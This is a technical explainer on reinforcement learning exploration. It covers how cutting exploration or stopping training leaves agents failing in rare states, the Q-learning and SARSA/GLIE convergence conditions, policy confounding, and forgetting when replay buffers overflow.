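However, the guarantee for real-time dynamic programming requires starting estimates at least as high as the true values, which makes untried actions look attractive. Reaching a target success rate doesn't guarantee that the agent has found the optimal policy, so the states it has stopped visiting may include a better route.

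The chapter's Shortcut Maze shows how this can happen. The agent first learns a long way around a barrier, and after 3,000 steps a shorter path opens on the other side. The old route still works, so a success rate based on reaching the goal would stay just as high, but the agent never discovers the shortcut. According to the chapter, even ε-greedy exploration is very unlikely to produce enough exploratory moves in a row to find it.

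An agent can also return to dangerous states that it had learned to avoid. Deep Q-learning usually trains a network on a store of recent experience. According to *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), once catastrophic episodes drop out of that store, the updated network no longer discourages the agent from going back. An agent that kept its value estimates in a table would retain the old estimates for states it had stopped visiting.

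*Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) describes an agent that still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps. Starting more episodes from situations that had ended badly made it more cautious but didn't improve its average reward. Rare crashes can have little effect on average reward, so it may be a poor test of this change.

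### Lowering exploration and stopping learning

Lowering exploration changes which actions the agent tries, while stopping learning prevents any later experience, however bad, from changing the policy. A designer can do one without the other, but some training programs stop learning as soon as the agent reaches its target.

Stable-Baselines3, a widely used software library, has an option that ends training when the mean reward passes a threshold. The documentation for its predecessor, Stable Baselines, describes this as the point where "the model is good enough". The program checks the threshold whenever an evaluation gives a new best result, so training is more likely to end on a lucky evaluation. A situation that arises in 2% of episodes is absent from 82% of ten-episode evaluations.

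Once learning stops, the agent can't correct either kind of rare-state failure. If the environment produces the state in 2% of episodes and the agent always fails there, it will keep failing in those episodes. In the earlier example with actions X and Y, about 200 more episodes of learning would have corrected the bad action, even without exploration.

Continued training of a neural network can also produce some exploration, because each update changes the network's estimates for many states and sometimes changes which action looks best. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that in a typical run of deep Q-learning on Atari video games, a single update changes the greedy action in about 10% of states. The paper finds that training can therefore work without added randomness (ε = 0). This exploration stops when the updates stop, and it isn't aimed at rare states.

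An agent corrects its mistakes most reliably when it also acts on what it has learned. Ostrovski and colleagues tested this by splitting a trained Atari agent into two identical copies. One copy stopped learning but kept playing, and the other learned only from the first copy's games. The learning copy started with a nearly optimal policy but quickly got worse in all but the easiest games. In a related experiment with two separately initialised agents, the passive agent, which learned only from the active agent's games, did worse relative to the active agent when the active agent explored less.

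*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) similarly finds that training an agent on another agent's data does not provide the self-correction it would get from its own. These experiments show that more training on a fixed policy's data doesn't replace the feedback an agent gets from acting on its new estimates. They don't directly test a cut in exploration, because an agent that keeps learning after the cut normally still gets this feedback.

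Learning can also be slowed instead of stopped. In Chen's method, policy updates start at four times their base size. They begin shrinking when the training return exceeds 0.75, or at iteration 1,400 at the latest, and reach the base size over 300 iterations. The robot keeps learning after that, which gives it time to eliminate the last failures. With updates at the base size throughout, it took 14% more iterations to reach a mean score of 0.82.

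## What the convergence theorems for decaying exploration guarantee

An agent can still learn the best action in every state if it reduces exploration slowly enough. Two theorems give the conditions, one for Q-learning and one for a related method, SARSA. Both theorems apply to training that goes on forever. An exploration schedule can meet their conditions even if the agent enters a rare state only about once in a million episodes.

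### The theorem for Q-learning

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, prove that the estimates in a Q-learning table converge to the Q-values of the best possible policy. They converge "with probability 1", which means that the exceptions have a total probability of zero. The conditions are:

1. There are finitely many states and actions, and the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and reward.
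2. Rewards are bounded, and either the discount factor γ is below 1 or every episode must eventually end.
3. The table has a separate entry for every pair of state and action.
4. The agent updates every pair infinitely often.
5. For every pair, the learning rates add up to infinity and their squares add up to a finite number: Σ ηᵢ = ∞ and Σ ηᵢ² < ∞, where ηᵢ is the learning rate at the pair's i-th update.

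A learning rate of 1/(i + 1) meets the last condition, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … is about 0.64.

If the learning rate shrinks too fast, the estimate does not converge to the true value. Suppose an action always ends the episode with a reward of 1, and its estimate starts at 0. With a learning rate of 1/(i + 1)² on the i-th update, the first update removes a quarter of the error, the second removes a ninth of what is left, and so on. The updates never remove half of the original error, so the estimate approaches 0.5.

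When rewards are random, a constant learning rate keeps the estimate from converging. For example, if the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the learning rate stays at 0.1, the estimate fluctuates around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

The theorem has no other requirement for exploration, so an agent that always acts at random would meet its exploration requirement. Watkins and Dayan admit the fourth condition may seem strong but argue that no method could guarantee the best policy with a weaker one.

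Their proof turns the agent's experience into a card game. Each card records one step: the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the learning rate. A player who wants to take action a in state s searches the deck from the newest card down for a card with the same s and a. At each match, the player flips a biased coin whose chance of heads is the learning rate on the card. On heads, the player collects the reward, moves to the next state on the card and continues with only the cards older than that one. On tails, the player keeps searching. A player who runs out of cards receives the table's starting estimate for that pair, and the game ends.

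Watkins and Dayan show that the Q-learning estimates are exactly the best average scores possible in this game. As the deck grows, the game becomes an accurate copy of the environment, so the estimates approach the true values. The chance of missing on all i matching cards is

(1 − η₁) · (1 − η₂) · … · (1 − ηᵢ)

The weight on the initial estimate shrinks to 0 only if the learning rates add up to infinity. With learning rates of 1/(i + 1)², it shrinks only to 1/2, so half of the initial error remains. If the agent stops trying a state-action pair, the replay process used in the proof gets no new transitions for that pair, and its model of the action never improves.

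### SARSA and the GLIE condition

Q-learning updates its estimates with the highest estimate in the next state, whether or not the agent then takes that action. SARSA, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, uses the action a′ that the agent actually takes next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

A random move a′ with a low estimate lowers the estimate for the action before it. SARSA therefore learns the value of the agent's behaviour including its random moves, and it can find the values of the best policy only if the probability of those moves falls to zero.

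Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, introduce the name GLIE for exploration that dies out slowly enough. It has two conditions:

1. "Each action is executed infinitely often in every state that is visited infinitely often."
2. In the limit, the policy is greedy with respect to the current estimates, with probability 1.

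The convergence theorem for SARSA guarantees that its value estimates and policy both become optimal under GLIE exploration. It assumes that the values are stored in a table, the learning rates meet the same conditions as in the older Q-learning theorem, rewards have finite variance, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Q-learning with GLIE exploration has the same guarantee. The older theorem covers only the estimates, so it holds even if the agent behaves randomly forever.

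The proof relies on a property of Q-learning's average update, which brings the error of a pair down to at most γ times the largest error in the table. With γ = 0.9, a largest error of 1 shrinks to 0.9 once the agent has updated every pair enough times, then to 0.81, and below 0.1 after 22 such rounds. SARSA's update differs from Q-learning's by

γ · [ Q(s′, a′) − max Q(s′, b) ]

where the maximum is over all actions b. This term is zero when a′ is greedy. Singh and colleagues show that the estimates stay bounded, by placing them between those of two Q-learning processes, one that uses the highest estimate in the next state and one that uses the lowest. Since non-greedy actions become ever less likely, the average size of the extra term shrinks to zero and the errors still vanish.

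Each round depends on the largest error anywhere in the table, so a single pair that the agent stops updating can keep the errors from shrinking, including those of pairs that lead to it.

### States and rewards outside the guarantee

The first GLIE condition covers only actions in states that the agent visits infinitely often. An agent that walks through a one-way door and never comes back would meet the condition without learning anything more about the states it left.

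Singh and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the agent can get from every state to every other. Suppose it visited only some of the states infinitely often. In at least one of them, some action would have a chance of leading to a state outside that group. The agent would try that action infinitely often, so it would also reach the outside state infinitely often, which contradicts the supposition.

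In the five-by-five grid, each new episode starts in C1, so the agent can eventually get from any cell it can reach from there to any other. The guarantee therefore covers A3, even though reaching it takes two random moves. It doesn't cover A1, because no episode enters that cell. If one episode in a thousand started in A1, the guarantee would cover A1 too.

The theorems also assume that the agent sees its reward after every action. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right end. The agent starts near the small coin and must push a button that carries a penalty before it can see what either coin is worth.

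An agent that starts with high estimates and always acts greedily never pushes the button, because pushing it carries a known penalty. It keeps collecting the nearer coin without observing the reward, so its estimates for both coins stay high and it never learns that the other coin is worth more. High starting estimates can replace random exploration in an ordinary corridor, but not in this one.

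### Testing a schedule

An ε-greedy agent with K actions takes a particular non-greedy action with probability ε/K. Whether it meets the first GLIE condition depends on the sum of these probabilities over all visits to a state. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, infinitely many independent events happen if their probabilities sum to infinity, and only finitely many happen if the sum is finite. The agent's choices aren't independent, because each one affects later estimates, so Singh and colleagues use an extended version of the lemma.

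Geometric decay fails the test. With ε = dᵐ in episode m, the sum of all values of ε is d/(1 − d). For d = 0.9999 this is 9,999, so the agent makes about 10,000 random choices in total in a state it visits once per episode, however long it trains.

States further from the usual path need a separate check. Suppose every episode starts in the same state, and every state has two actions. In the starting state, the greedy action leads to the usual goal and the other leads to state U. In U, the greedy action also leads to the goal and the other leads to state V. The agent has found nothing that would change its greedy actions. It takes the non-greedy action in each state with probability ε/2, so an episode reaches V with probability (ε/2)².

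With ε = 1/m, the expected number of visits to U is ½ · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite. For V it is

¼ · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24 ≈ 0.41

Even if training never ends, the expected number of visits to V is less than one. The chance that the agent never enters V is the product of all the factors 1 − 1/(4m²), which equals 2/π, or about 64%. This schedule isn't GLIE, because the agent visits U infinitely often but tries the non-greedy action there only finitely often.

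Singh and colleagues avoid this by giving each state its own ε. They prove that ε = c/n(s) is GLIE for any c between 0 and 1, where n(s) is the number of visits to state s so far. The argument also works for c = 1, which only makes the agent's first choice in each state completely random.

In the starting state, n(s) equals the episode number, so the chance of going to U in episode m is still 1/(2m). In U, ε now depends on the number of visits to U, so on the j-th visit the agent continues to V with probability 1/(2j). Since the agent visits U infinitely often, these probabilities add up to infinity, and it also visits V infinitely often.

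But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows very slowly. After a million terms it is only 14.4, so the agent enters U about 7.2 times on average in a million episodes. Seven visits to U lead to an average of ½ · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/7) ≈ 1.3 visits to V. Allowing for chance variation in the number of visits to U gives the same figure after rounding. The agent would need more than 10¹⁹⁶ episodes to average 3 visits to V.

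| Schedule | Average visits to U in a million episodes | Average visits to V in a million episodes | Average visits to V in infinite training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.9999ᵐ | 5,000 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| ε = 1/m | 7 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| ε = 1/√m | 1,000 | 3.6 | infinite |
| ε = 1/n(s) | 7 | 1.3 | infinite |
| ε = 0.01 | 5,000 | 25 | infinite |

Over a million episodes, an agent using the geometric schedule visits V almost a thousand times as often as one using ε = 1/n(s), even though only the second schedule passes the GLIE test. Passing the test is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent covers rare states in a training run of realistic length.

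The schedule ε = 1/√m covers V, but not a state three deviations from the path. Even with infinite training, the expected number of visits to that state would be only 0.33. A schedule of ε = m^(−1/k) covers states up to k deviations away. A schedule based on the episode number has to decay more slowly in environments where some states are more deviations away, whereas one based on n(s) adjusts automatically.

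Designers often choose schedules without regard to GLIE. *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* quotes both GLIE conditions, but the geometric schedules it tests violate the first. It also tests an inverse schedule, which earned the highest average reward but did very badly when the network replayed its most surprising experiences more often than others. Results varied too widely between runs to show which schedule is best.

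Softmax exploration can also be GLIE. Singh and colleagues set the temperature to C(s)/ln n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to state s and C(s) is the largest gap between action-value estimates in that state. With a gap of 1, the temperature is still 0.07 after a million visits. With K actions, each action keeps a probability of at least 1/(K · n(s)), the same guaranteed minimum as ε-greedy with ε = 1/n(s).

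Even exploration that never decreases can reach some states much less often than others. In *State-Separated SARSA*, Tanimoto and Fukumizu (2024) study gambling machines whose payouts depend on how many rounds have passed since the player last used them. With six machines and the count of rounds capped at six, a player who always chooses at random uses a given machine at a count of six in 6.7% of rounds, but at a count of five in only 1.3%.

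Parisi and colleagues steer the agent directly to neglected pairs. At each step t, the agent finds the pair it has tried least often and divides log t by the number of tries. If the result is above a threshold, it travels to that pair, and otherwise it acts greedily. With a threshold of 1, it will have tried every pair at least about 14 times after a million steps, if it can reach them quickly enough. This method is GLIE and covers V much better than ε = 1/n(s), but the agent needs a count for every pair and a policy for reaching any of them.

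### Stopping completely or keeping a minimum

A performance trigger that permanently sets ε to 0 violates the first GLIE condition, because the agent makes only finitely many random moves before then. Maroti's rule sets ε to 0 in this way in CartPole, and the rule ε = 1 − p has the same effect if the measured success rate p reaches 100% and stays there.

Singh and colleagues point out that Q-learning and SARSA have identical updates when the agent always acts greedily, and that neither is then guaranteed to converge to the best policy. They also list successful systems that learned this way, including a world-class backgammon program and controllers for elevators and mobile phone networks. So an agent can do well without meeting the convergence conditions. In backgammon, the dice probably helped by producing varied positions without random moves from the player.

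If ε never falls below a positive minimum, such as 0.01, the Q-learning theorem still applies. The agent keeps trying every action in every state it can reach, and its estimates converge to those of the best policy. The designer can then switch to the greedy policy.

Keeping SARSA's exploration rate above a fixed positive minimum violates the second GLIE condition, which requires the policy to become greedy in the limit. Singh and colleagues prove that SARSA still converges, but to the best policy for an agent that must keep taking random actions.

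Cliff walking, a standard textbook example, shows the difference. The agent crosses a grid with 4 rows and 12 columns, from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right corner. The ten cells between those corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 points for a fall, which also sends it back to the start.

The shortest route takes 13 steps and runs along the edge. With ε = 0.1 and four directions, the agent has a 2.5% chance of stepping off the cliff from each cell beside it. Over ten such cells, the chance of a fall is 22%, which lowers the average return by about 22 points. Staying one row further from the edge adds only two steps.

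Q-learning learns the route along the edge. That is the best route for an agent that makes no random moves, but the agent keeps falling while it explores. SARSA's estimates include the falls, so it learns a safer route.

Singh and colleagues give a smaller example with three states and γ = 0.9. In one state, the first action is worth 75.8 and the second 74.9 if the agent never explores. If it takes exploratory actions half of the time, the second action becomes slightly better, at 58.8 to 58.6, because the first leads to a state where a random move can sharply reduce the return.

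Suppose a trigger sets ε to 0 once the SARSA agent reliably reaches the goal on the longer, safer route. The edge is now the best route because the agent no longer makes random moves. But its estimates for the edge still reflect the earlier falls, and it can't correct them without going there, so it keeps taking the safer route. Under a GLIE schedule, the agent would eventually switch to the edge.

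A permanent minimum exploration rate also has a theoretical drawback. Convergence requires the learning rate to shrink towards zero, so the agent keeps making random moves but learns less and less from them. Singh and colleagues call this approach "somewhat self-contradictory". A constant learning rate would let the agent adapt to a changing environment, but its estimates would never settle.

### How long convergence takes

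The theorems don't limit how long convergence takes, and some learning rates that meet their conditions make it extremely slow. *Learning Rates for Q-learning* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) proves that training time grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, if the learning rate is 1/t, but only polynomially if it is 1/t^ω with ω between 1/2 and 1.

This slowness appears even when there is nothing to explore. Suppose there is one state and one action, the reward is always 0 and the estimate starts at 1. Each update multiplies the estimate by 1 − η · (1 − γ). To bring it below 0.1 takes:

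| Discount factor γ | Updates with η = 1/t | Updates with η = 1/t^0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 5 billion | about 1,900 |
| 0.99 | almost 10¹⁰⁰ | about 12 million |

These are update counts for a single pair. Under the schedule with ε = 1/n(s), the agent updates pairs in V about once in a million episodes, so even 1,900 updates would be impractical.

Exploration adds its own delay, which theorists often measure by the covering time, the number of steps an agent needs, from any starting point, to have a good chance of trying every state-action pair. In the example with U and V, trying the non-greedy action in V requires three deviations in a row, which takes 8,000 episodes on average at ε = 0.1 and 8 million at ε = 0.01. If ε keeps falling, there is no fixed covering time, because each pass through all the pairs tends to take longer than the last.

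Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-assumption Analysis Of Q-learning With Time-varying Policies*, prove a finite-time bound for agents whose policy changes as they learn. They assume only that some policy can keep moving between all states. The number of steps needed to reduce the average size of the largest error to ξ grows with 1/ξ², so halving the error takes four times as many steps. Learning from a separate, fixed exploration policy has the same rate, but Nanda and Chen's bound worsens faster when exploration is poor.

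In *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LD2Z learning rate and its generalization*, Bonnerjee, Lou and Wu study a learning rate that falls linearly to zero over a planned number of steps. They note that constant rates leave a persistent error and polynomially decaying rates can make convergence very slow, while the linear schedule has done well in experiments. Its drawback for rare states is that an agent that first enters a state in the last 1% of training has at most 1% of the original learning rate left to correct its estimates there.

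### When states share parameters

All the guarantees above are for learners that store their values in a table. Singh and colleagues exclude function approximation, where states share parameters, and Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a table.

In a small example of what can go wrong, two states share one weight w, and their estimated values are w and 2w. The first state leads to the second, where the episode ends. There is only one action and no reward, so both true values are 0 and w = 0 gives them exactly.

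Take γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1. An update in the first state compares w with 0.9 · 2w and changes the weight to

w + 0.1 · (1.8w − w) = 1.08w

An update in the second state compares 2w with 0. Its estimate changes twice as fast as w, so the update is also twice as strong:

w + 0.1 · (0 − 2w) · 2 = 0.6w

If the program updates both states equally often, each pair of updates multiplies the weight w by about 0.65, so w shrinks to 0. If it updates only the first state, w grows by 8% each time and is about 2,200 times as large after 100 updates. Such growth can happen when a program trains on stored experience and draws some states more often than others.

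With a table, the second state's estimate would stay outdated, and the first state's estimate would settle at a value based on it. With a shared weight, dropping one state from training can make the estimates for both grow without limit.

ε-greedy exploration creates another difficulty. When two actions have almost equal estimates, a tiny change in a weight can switch the greedy action. The agent then visits different states, and the new data may push the weight back again. Softmax exploration changes the probabilities smoothly, which makes the mathematics easier.

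Guarantees are weaker for linear approximation, where each estimate is a weighted sum of features, than for tables. If a Q-learning agent mixes softmax exploration with a fixed share of random actions, its weights stay bounded under certain conditions, but its estimates may not converge to the values of the best policy. For deep networks with ε-greedy exploration, proofs usually need strong extra assumptions, such as a network that can represent the true values exactly.

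### Why a rational learner may stop exploring

GLIE doesn't account for the reward a learner loses by exploring. A learner that does account for it may have good reason to stop exploring before it has found the best action. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a shop that doesn't know how well its goods will sell at different prices. It can learn about a price by charging it, but charging the wrong price loses money. Rothschild showed that a shop following the best possible plan may settle on the wrong price forever.

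In an example with two actions, one is known to give an average reward of 0.6. The other gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the learner thinks it equally likely to be good, giving 1 in 80% of tries, or bad, giving 1 in 40%. The learner therefore expects an average reward of 0.6 from either action, so trying the unknown action for the first time doesn't lower the expected reward on that try.

Each time the unknown action yields 0, the odds that it is good fall to a third of their previous value. After five 0s in a row from the start, the probability that it is good is 0.4%. With a discount factor of 0.99 per try, another try is worthwhile only if this probability is at least 1%, even if that try would reveal for certain whether the action is good. The learner therefore stops trying the action permanently by the fifth 0 in such a run. A good action has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of yielding 0 on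 each of its first five tries.

The same reasoning justifies much less exploration in a rare state. Suppose the choice arises in only one episode in a thousand, and the learner discounts rewards by 0.99 per episode. A reward on the next visit to that state is worth only 0.09 of a reward now, on average. Another try is worthwhile only if the action is at least 48% likely to be good. A single bad result lowers that probability to 25%, so the learner gives up. If the action is good, the learner has a 20% chance of abandoning it after one try.

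Whether this is sensible depends on how heavily the learner discounts the future. A company that trains one agent and then runs thousands of copies for years will meet the rare state many times, so it should value what the agent learns there much more than this learner does. Rothschild's shop also stops testing a price because of what it knows about that price, whereas a designer who cuts exploration once the agent reaches a target success rate doesn't consider what the agent knows about each state.

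## What a network does in states it has stopped visiting

A table keeps its last estimate, or its starting value, for a state the agent no longer visits during training. A neural network shares its weights between states, so training on other states can change its output for that state.

In the five-by-five grid, suppose a program estimates the value of going straight from a cell by adding two numbers, one for the cell's column and one for its row. All the numbers start at 0. If the program trains only on going straight from C4, which earns a reward of 1, the numbers for column 4 and row C both rise to 0.5. Its estimate for going straight from B4 is then 0.5, although that move ends in B5 and misses the goal. An agent that lands in B4 will go straight, because it has never tried "down" and still estimates it at 0. Going straight from B3 would be harmless, because the agent could still go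 down from B4 to the goal.

Reducing exploration makes bad guesses more likely in two ways. The agent's routine can make an observation redundant, so the network learns to ignore it. The network can also lose a skill when training no longer includes the experience it learned that skill from.

### How a routine makes an observation redundant

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) uses the term policy confounding for cases where an agent learns to rely on a pattern that its own policy creates. Its main example is the Frozen T-Maze, where the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The agent can always see its location, but it has to remember the signal. The reward is 1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each step.

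The signal becomes redundant in four steps:

1. At first, the agent wanders. It can reach most cells after either signal, so its location doesn't show which goal is the right one.
2. It learns a short path to each goal. After a green signal it moves up and takes the upper path, and after a purple signal it moves down and takes the lower path.
3. As exploration falls, the agent stops leaving these paths. Every visit to the upper path now follows a green signal.
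4. After the first move, location predicts the reward as well as the signal does. The network can ignore the signal from then on without losing any reward.

This requires two paths that don't overlap. The maze has other shortest routes, and an agent that kept varying its route would still need the signal.

A few exceptions may not be enough to keep the network using the signal. Suppose 1% of training steps on the upper path come from episodes with a purple signal. A batch of 32 steps from that path, the batch size Suau and colleagues used for PPO, has a 72% chance of containing none of them. At 0.1%, the chance is 97%. In either case, most updates contain no evidence that the signal matters on that path.

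Suau and colleagues describe this with state representations, which are the subsets of observed variables that an agent keeps. A representation is Markov if its variables determine the reward and the probabilities of what happens next, for every state and action. A Markov representation is minimal if removing any of its variables would break this condition. In the maze, the minimal representation is the signal and the current location.

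A π-Markov representation has to meet the same condition only in the states that the policy π visits and for the actions it takes there. It is π-minimal if the agent can't drop anything more from it. For the policy in step 3, the location alone is π-minimal after the first move. For a policy that never leaves the start, the agent needs no variables.

Suau and colleagues prove that a policy never requires more variables than a minimal representation contains, and sometimes requires fewer. When a policy requires fewer, the agent's predictions may fail if something other than that policy determines where the agent goes. For example, an agent that follows its policy to the green goal always receives a reward of 1, but if someone places it there regardless of the signal, the reward can be 1 or −1.

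A π-minimal representation can include variables that have nothing to do with the task. If every episode has the same start and the same sequence of moves, the number of steps taken shows where the agent is, so the network can choose its moves from the step count and ignore its location. The agent's behaviour creates this misleading pattern, whereas in goal misgeneralisation, a related failure, the training environment contains it.

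### What happened on the ice

Suau and colleagues trained PPO agents in the ordinary maze and tested them in a version with ice in the middle, which moves the agent between the upper and lower paths. An agent that saw green and slid down must remember the signal to find the right goal. An agent that uses only its location follows the lower path to the purple goal and gets a reward of −1.

Averaged over ten runs, returns in both versions rose together at first. Once the agents had committed to their paths, returns fell on the ice but stayed high in the ordinary maze. Suau and colleagues plot the returns but give no numerical values for them in the text.

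The same pattern also appeared in two other small environments. In Key2Door, the agent has to fetch a key before it opens a door, and the test starts it close to the door without the key. In Diversion, the test forces the agent onto a row it normally never enters. The agent in Diversion can always see which row it is in, so policy confounding isn't limited to tasks that need memory.

To check whether the agents in the maze had stopped using the signal, Suau and colleagues gave the network the same history twice, changing only the colour of the signal, and compared the action probabilities. Before training, the colour made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps, it had a strong effect near the end of the upper path. By 100,000 steps, this effect was gone, and the colour mattered mainly at the start. The network had therefore learned to use the signal late in the maze and then lost this ability.

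Measuring the success rate in the ordinary maze would not reveal the loss. Continued learning after exploration is reduced therefore also has a drawback, because it gives the network time to lose information that matters only off the usual path. An agent that stopped learning earlier might have done better on the ice.

Suau and colleagues designed these environments to expose the problem and left open how often it occurs in realistic tasks. They cite earlier reports of similar behaviour, including agents that used a game's timer or the clouds in its background as cues.

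### Giving rare steps more weight

PPO's failure on the ice may have been partly due to a common implementation detail, according to Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*. PPO and related methods change the probability of an action in proportion to a score. This score can be the Q-value, but most methods use the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average total reward the agent gets starting from state s under its current policy. Subtracting it makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. Suau shows that this subtraction also gives rare steps more weight when the network can't tell two states apart.

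He uses a version of Key2Door where the agent can see whether it has the key. The corridor has locations 0 to 6, with the key at one end and the door at the other, and the agent starts at location 2. Suppose the network looks only at the location. At location 6, going right has a value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. The advantages depend on how often the agent is there without the key:

| Probability of the best action in each state | Share of visits to location 6 with the key | Advantage of going right with the key | Advantage of going right without the key |
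|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With Q-values as scores, every step to the right with the key pushes the network towards "right" at full strength, and a step to the right without the key has no effect. With advantages, the push towards "right" fades as the policy improves, while a mistaken step to the right without the key pushes the network strongly away from "right". In the last row, the mistaken step has more than 150 times the weight of the correct one.

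Suau derives a general formula for this effect:

A = (1 − P) · (Q − Q̃)

P is the probability of this state and action among all those that look the same to the network, and Q̃ is the average value of the others. For going right with the key in the first row, P is 0.832 · 0.5 = 0.416 and Q̃ is about 0.477, which gives 0.584 · 0.523 ≈ 0.305. As a state-action pair becomes more common, P approaches 1 and the pair's weight shrinks. But the formula can't help with a step that never occurs in training.

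In Suau's experiments, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in the training and test versions of all three environments, while agents trained on Q-values did poorly in the test versions. The 2023 PPO agents had failed even though PPO normally uses advantages. Suau attributes this to most PPO implementations rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard spread, which removes the difference in weight between common and rare steps. When he compared PPO with and without rescaling in Key2Door, the agents with rescaling failed the test.

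Larger batches also helped agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion, probably because a large batch is more likely to contain the rare cases. They made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

More varied experience may also explain the results in the Frozen T-Maze. Agents trained on advantages kept using several routes, whereas those trained on Q-values settled on one route for each signal. When routes vary, location never becomes a reliable substitute for the signal. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the weights themselves and how much from the varied experience. Suau draws no conclusions about larger problems and says that advantages don't guarantee a representation based on real causes.

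### When old experience leaves the buffer

Shared weights can also make a correct estimate wrong. In the example with column and row numbers, suppose the program has learned the right value for B4 and later raises its estimate for C4 by 0.2. Half of the change goes into the number for column 4, so the estimate for B4 rises by 0.1. An agent that still visited B4 would soon correct the error.

Deep Q-learning, SAC and some other methods limit this damage by training on a store of recent experience, called a replay buffer. Once the buffer is full, each new step usually replaces the oldest one. The agent therefore keeps training on early exploratory moves for a while after exploration ends, and for longer if the buffer is larger.

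Suau and colleagues also tested deep Q-learning in the Frozen T-Maze, lowering ε from 1 to 0 over the first 20,000 steps. A buffer of 10,000 steps loses the last exploratory move by step 30,000, and agents with this buffer got worse on the ice. A buffer of 100,000 steps would keep that move until step 120,000, and agents with it did well in both versions of the maze. Keeping ε at 0.1 also prevented the decline with the small buffer. The exploration settings suggest that the runs lasted about 100,000 steps, so the larger buffer probably never discarded anything and may only have delayed the loss of exploratory moves.

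Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) ran a longer experiment in which a large buffer did overflow. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained agents to park a simulated car. The agents practised four tasks in a row for 500,000 steps each: perpendicular parking, diagonal parking at 25° and at 50°, and parallel parking.

PPO, which discards its experience after each round of updates, lost most of its skill at perpendicular parking soon after the first switch. By the end of the sequence, its performance on the three earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. SAC, with a buffer of a million steps, kept its skill at perpendicular parking until about step 1.25 million. It began to forget while a quarter of the buffer, which then covered steps 250,000 to 1.25 million, still came from that task.

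The network was large enough for all four tasks. When Nolle and colleagues picked a task at random for each episode, the agents succeeded about as often as agents trained on one task alone. This suggests that the loss came from the order of the training data. However, the experiment didn't vary the buffer size. It was also the researchers who switched the tasks, whereas in the Frozen T-Maze the agents' own routine made the other routes rare.

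Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, studied skills that an agent loses because it doesn't get far enough to use them. They started with a simulated robot arm that could already remove a bolt from a wall and push an object around a wall. In the new task, it had to hammer in a nail and push another object before using those skills. While the robot was learning the first two stages, it didn't reach the later ones, and it forgot how to do them. It ended up learning no faster than a robot that started from scratch. When the training also penalised the robot for departing from its old policy in stored states from the later stages, it completed all four stages in 80% of episodes.

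Wołczyk and colleagues found a similar problem in NetHack, a game set in a dungeon with many levels. Their starting policy imitated a strong program and scored about 5,000 points, but it rarely left the first level. Further training made it worse, and its performance on deeper levels fell quickly. When they added a penalty for departing from the original policy, training raised the score to more than 10,000. This suggests that the agent's earlier skills were worth keeping and that ordinary training had destroyed them.

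*Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (2020) reports an earlier example. After reinforcement learning, agents that had first learned from human play were better at the early parts of a task but completed the later, rarely reached parts significantly less often than before. Their overall score fell because the later parts were worth much more.

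Forgetting is harder to establish when researchers observe only the failures. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* suggests that forgetting caused its agent's periodic crashes, but the results of extra practice, described earlier, don't show whether it did.

A network can also keep old knowledge while it learns something new. In an experiment from *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023), an agent learned to predict what would happen in its environment. An object appeared after 500,000 steps and disappeared after 1.5 million. Emptying the replay buffer when the object disappeared made the agent's predictions about it much worse. An agent with a large buffer that trained more often on newer states forgot far less.

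### Amidar with one segment filled in

Researchers can test what a trained agent does off its usual path by starting it there. Witty and colleagues did this in 2018 with Amidar, a game where the player earns points by moving along the line segments of a grid while avoiding five enemies. In the original game, every episode begins in the same position and the enemies follow fixed routes.

In one test, the only change Witty and colleagues made was to fill in one segment before the agent started. The agent had slightly less to do, but its reward fell by an order of magnitude.

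They also tested larger sets of off-policy and unreachable states. For the off-policy states, they let a person or a different agent play for 100 to 900 steps before the tested agent took over, or made the tested agent take 10 or 20 random actions partway through a game. For the unreachable states, they used their own version of the game to remove or shift enemies, add a segment, fill in one to four segments, or move the player's starting position before play began.

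The agent overestimated the value of states in both groups, whereas in ordinary games its errors were small and about as often too low as too high. The errors were larger in the unreachable states, and episodes there ended sooner. The worst results came from filled segments and new starting positions, where the agent mostly stood still and often ended the episode without completing any segments.

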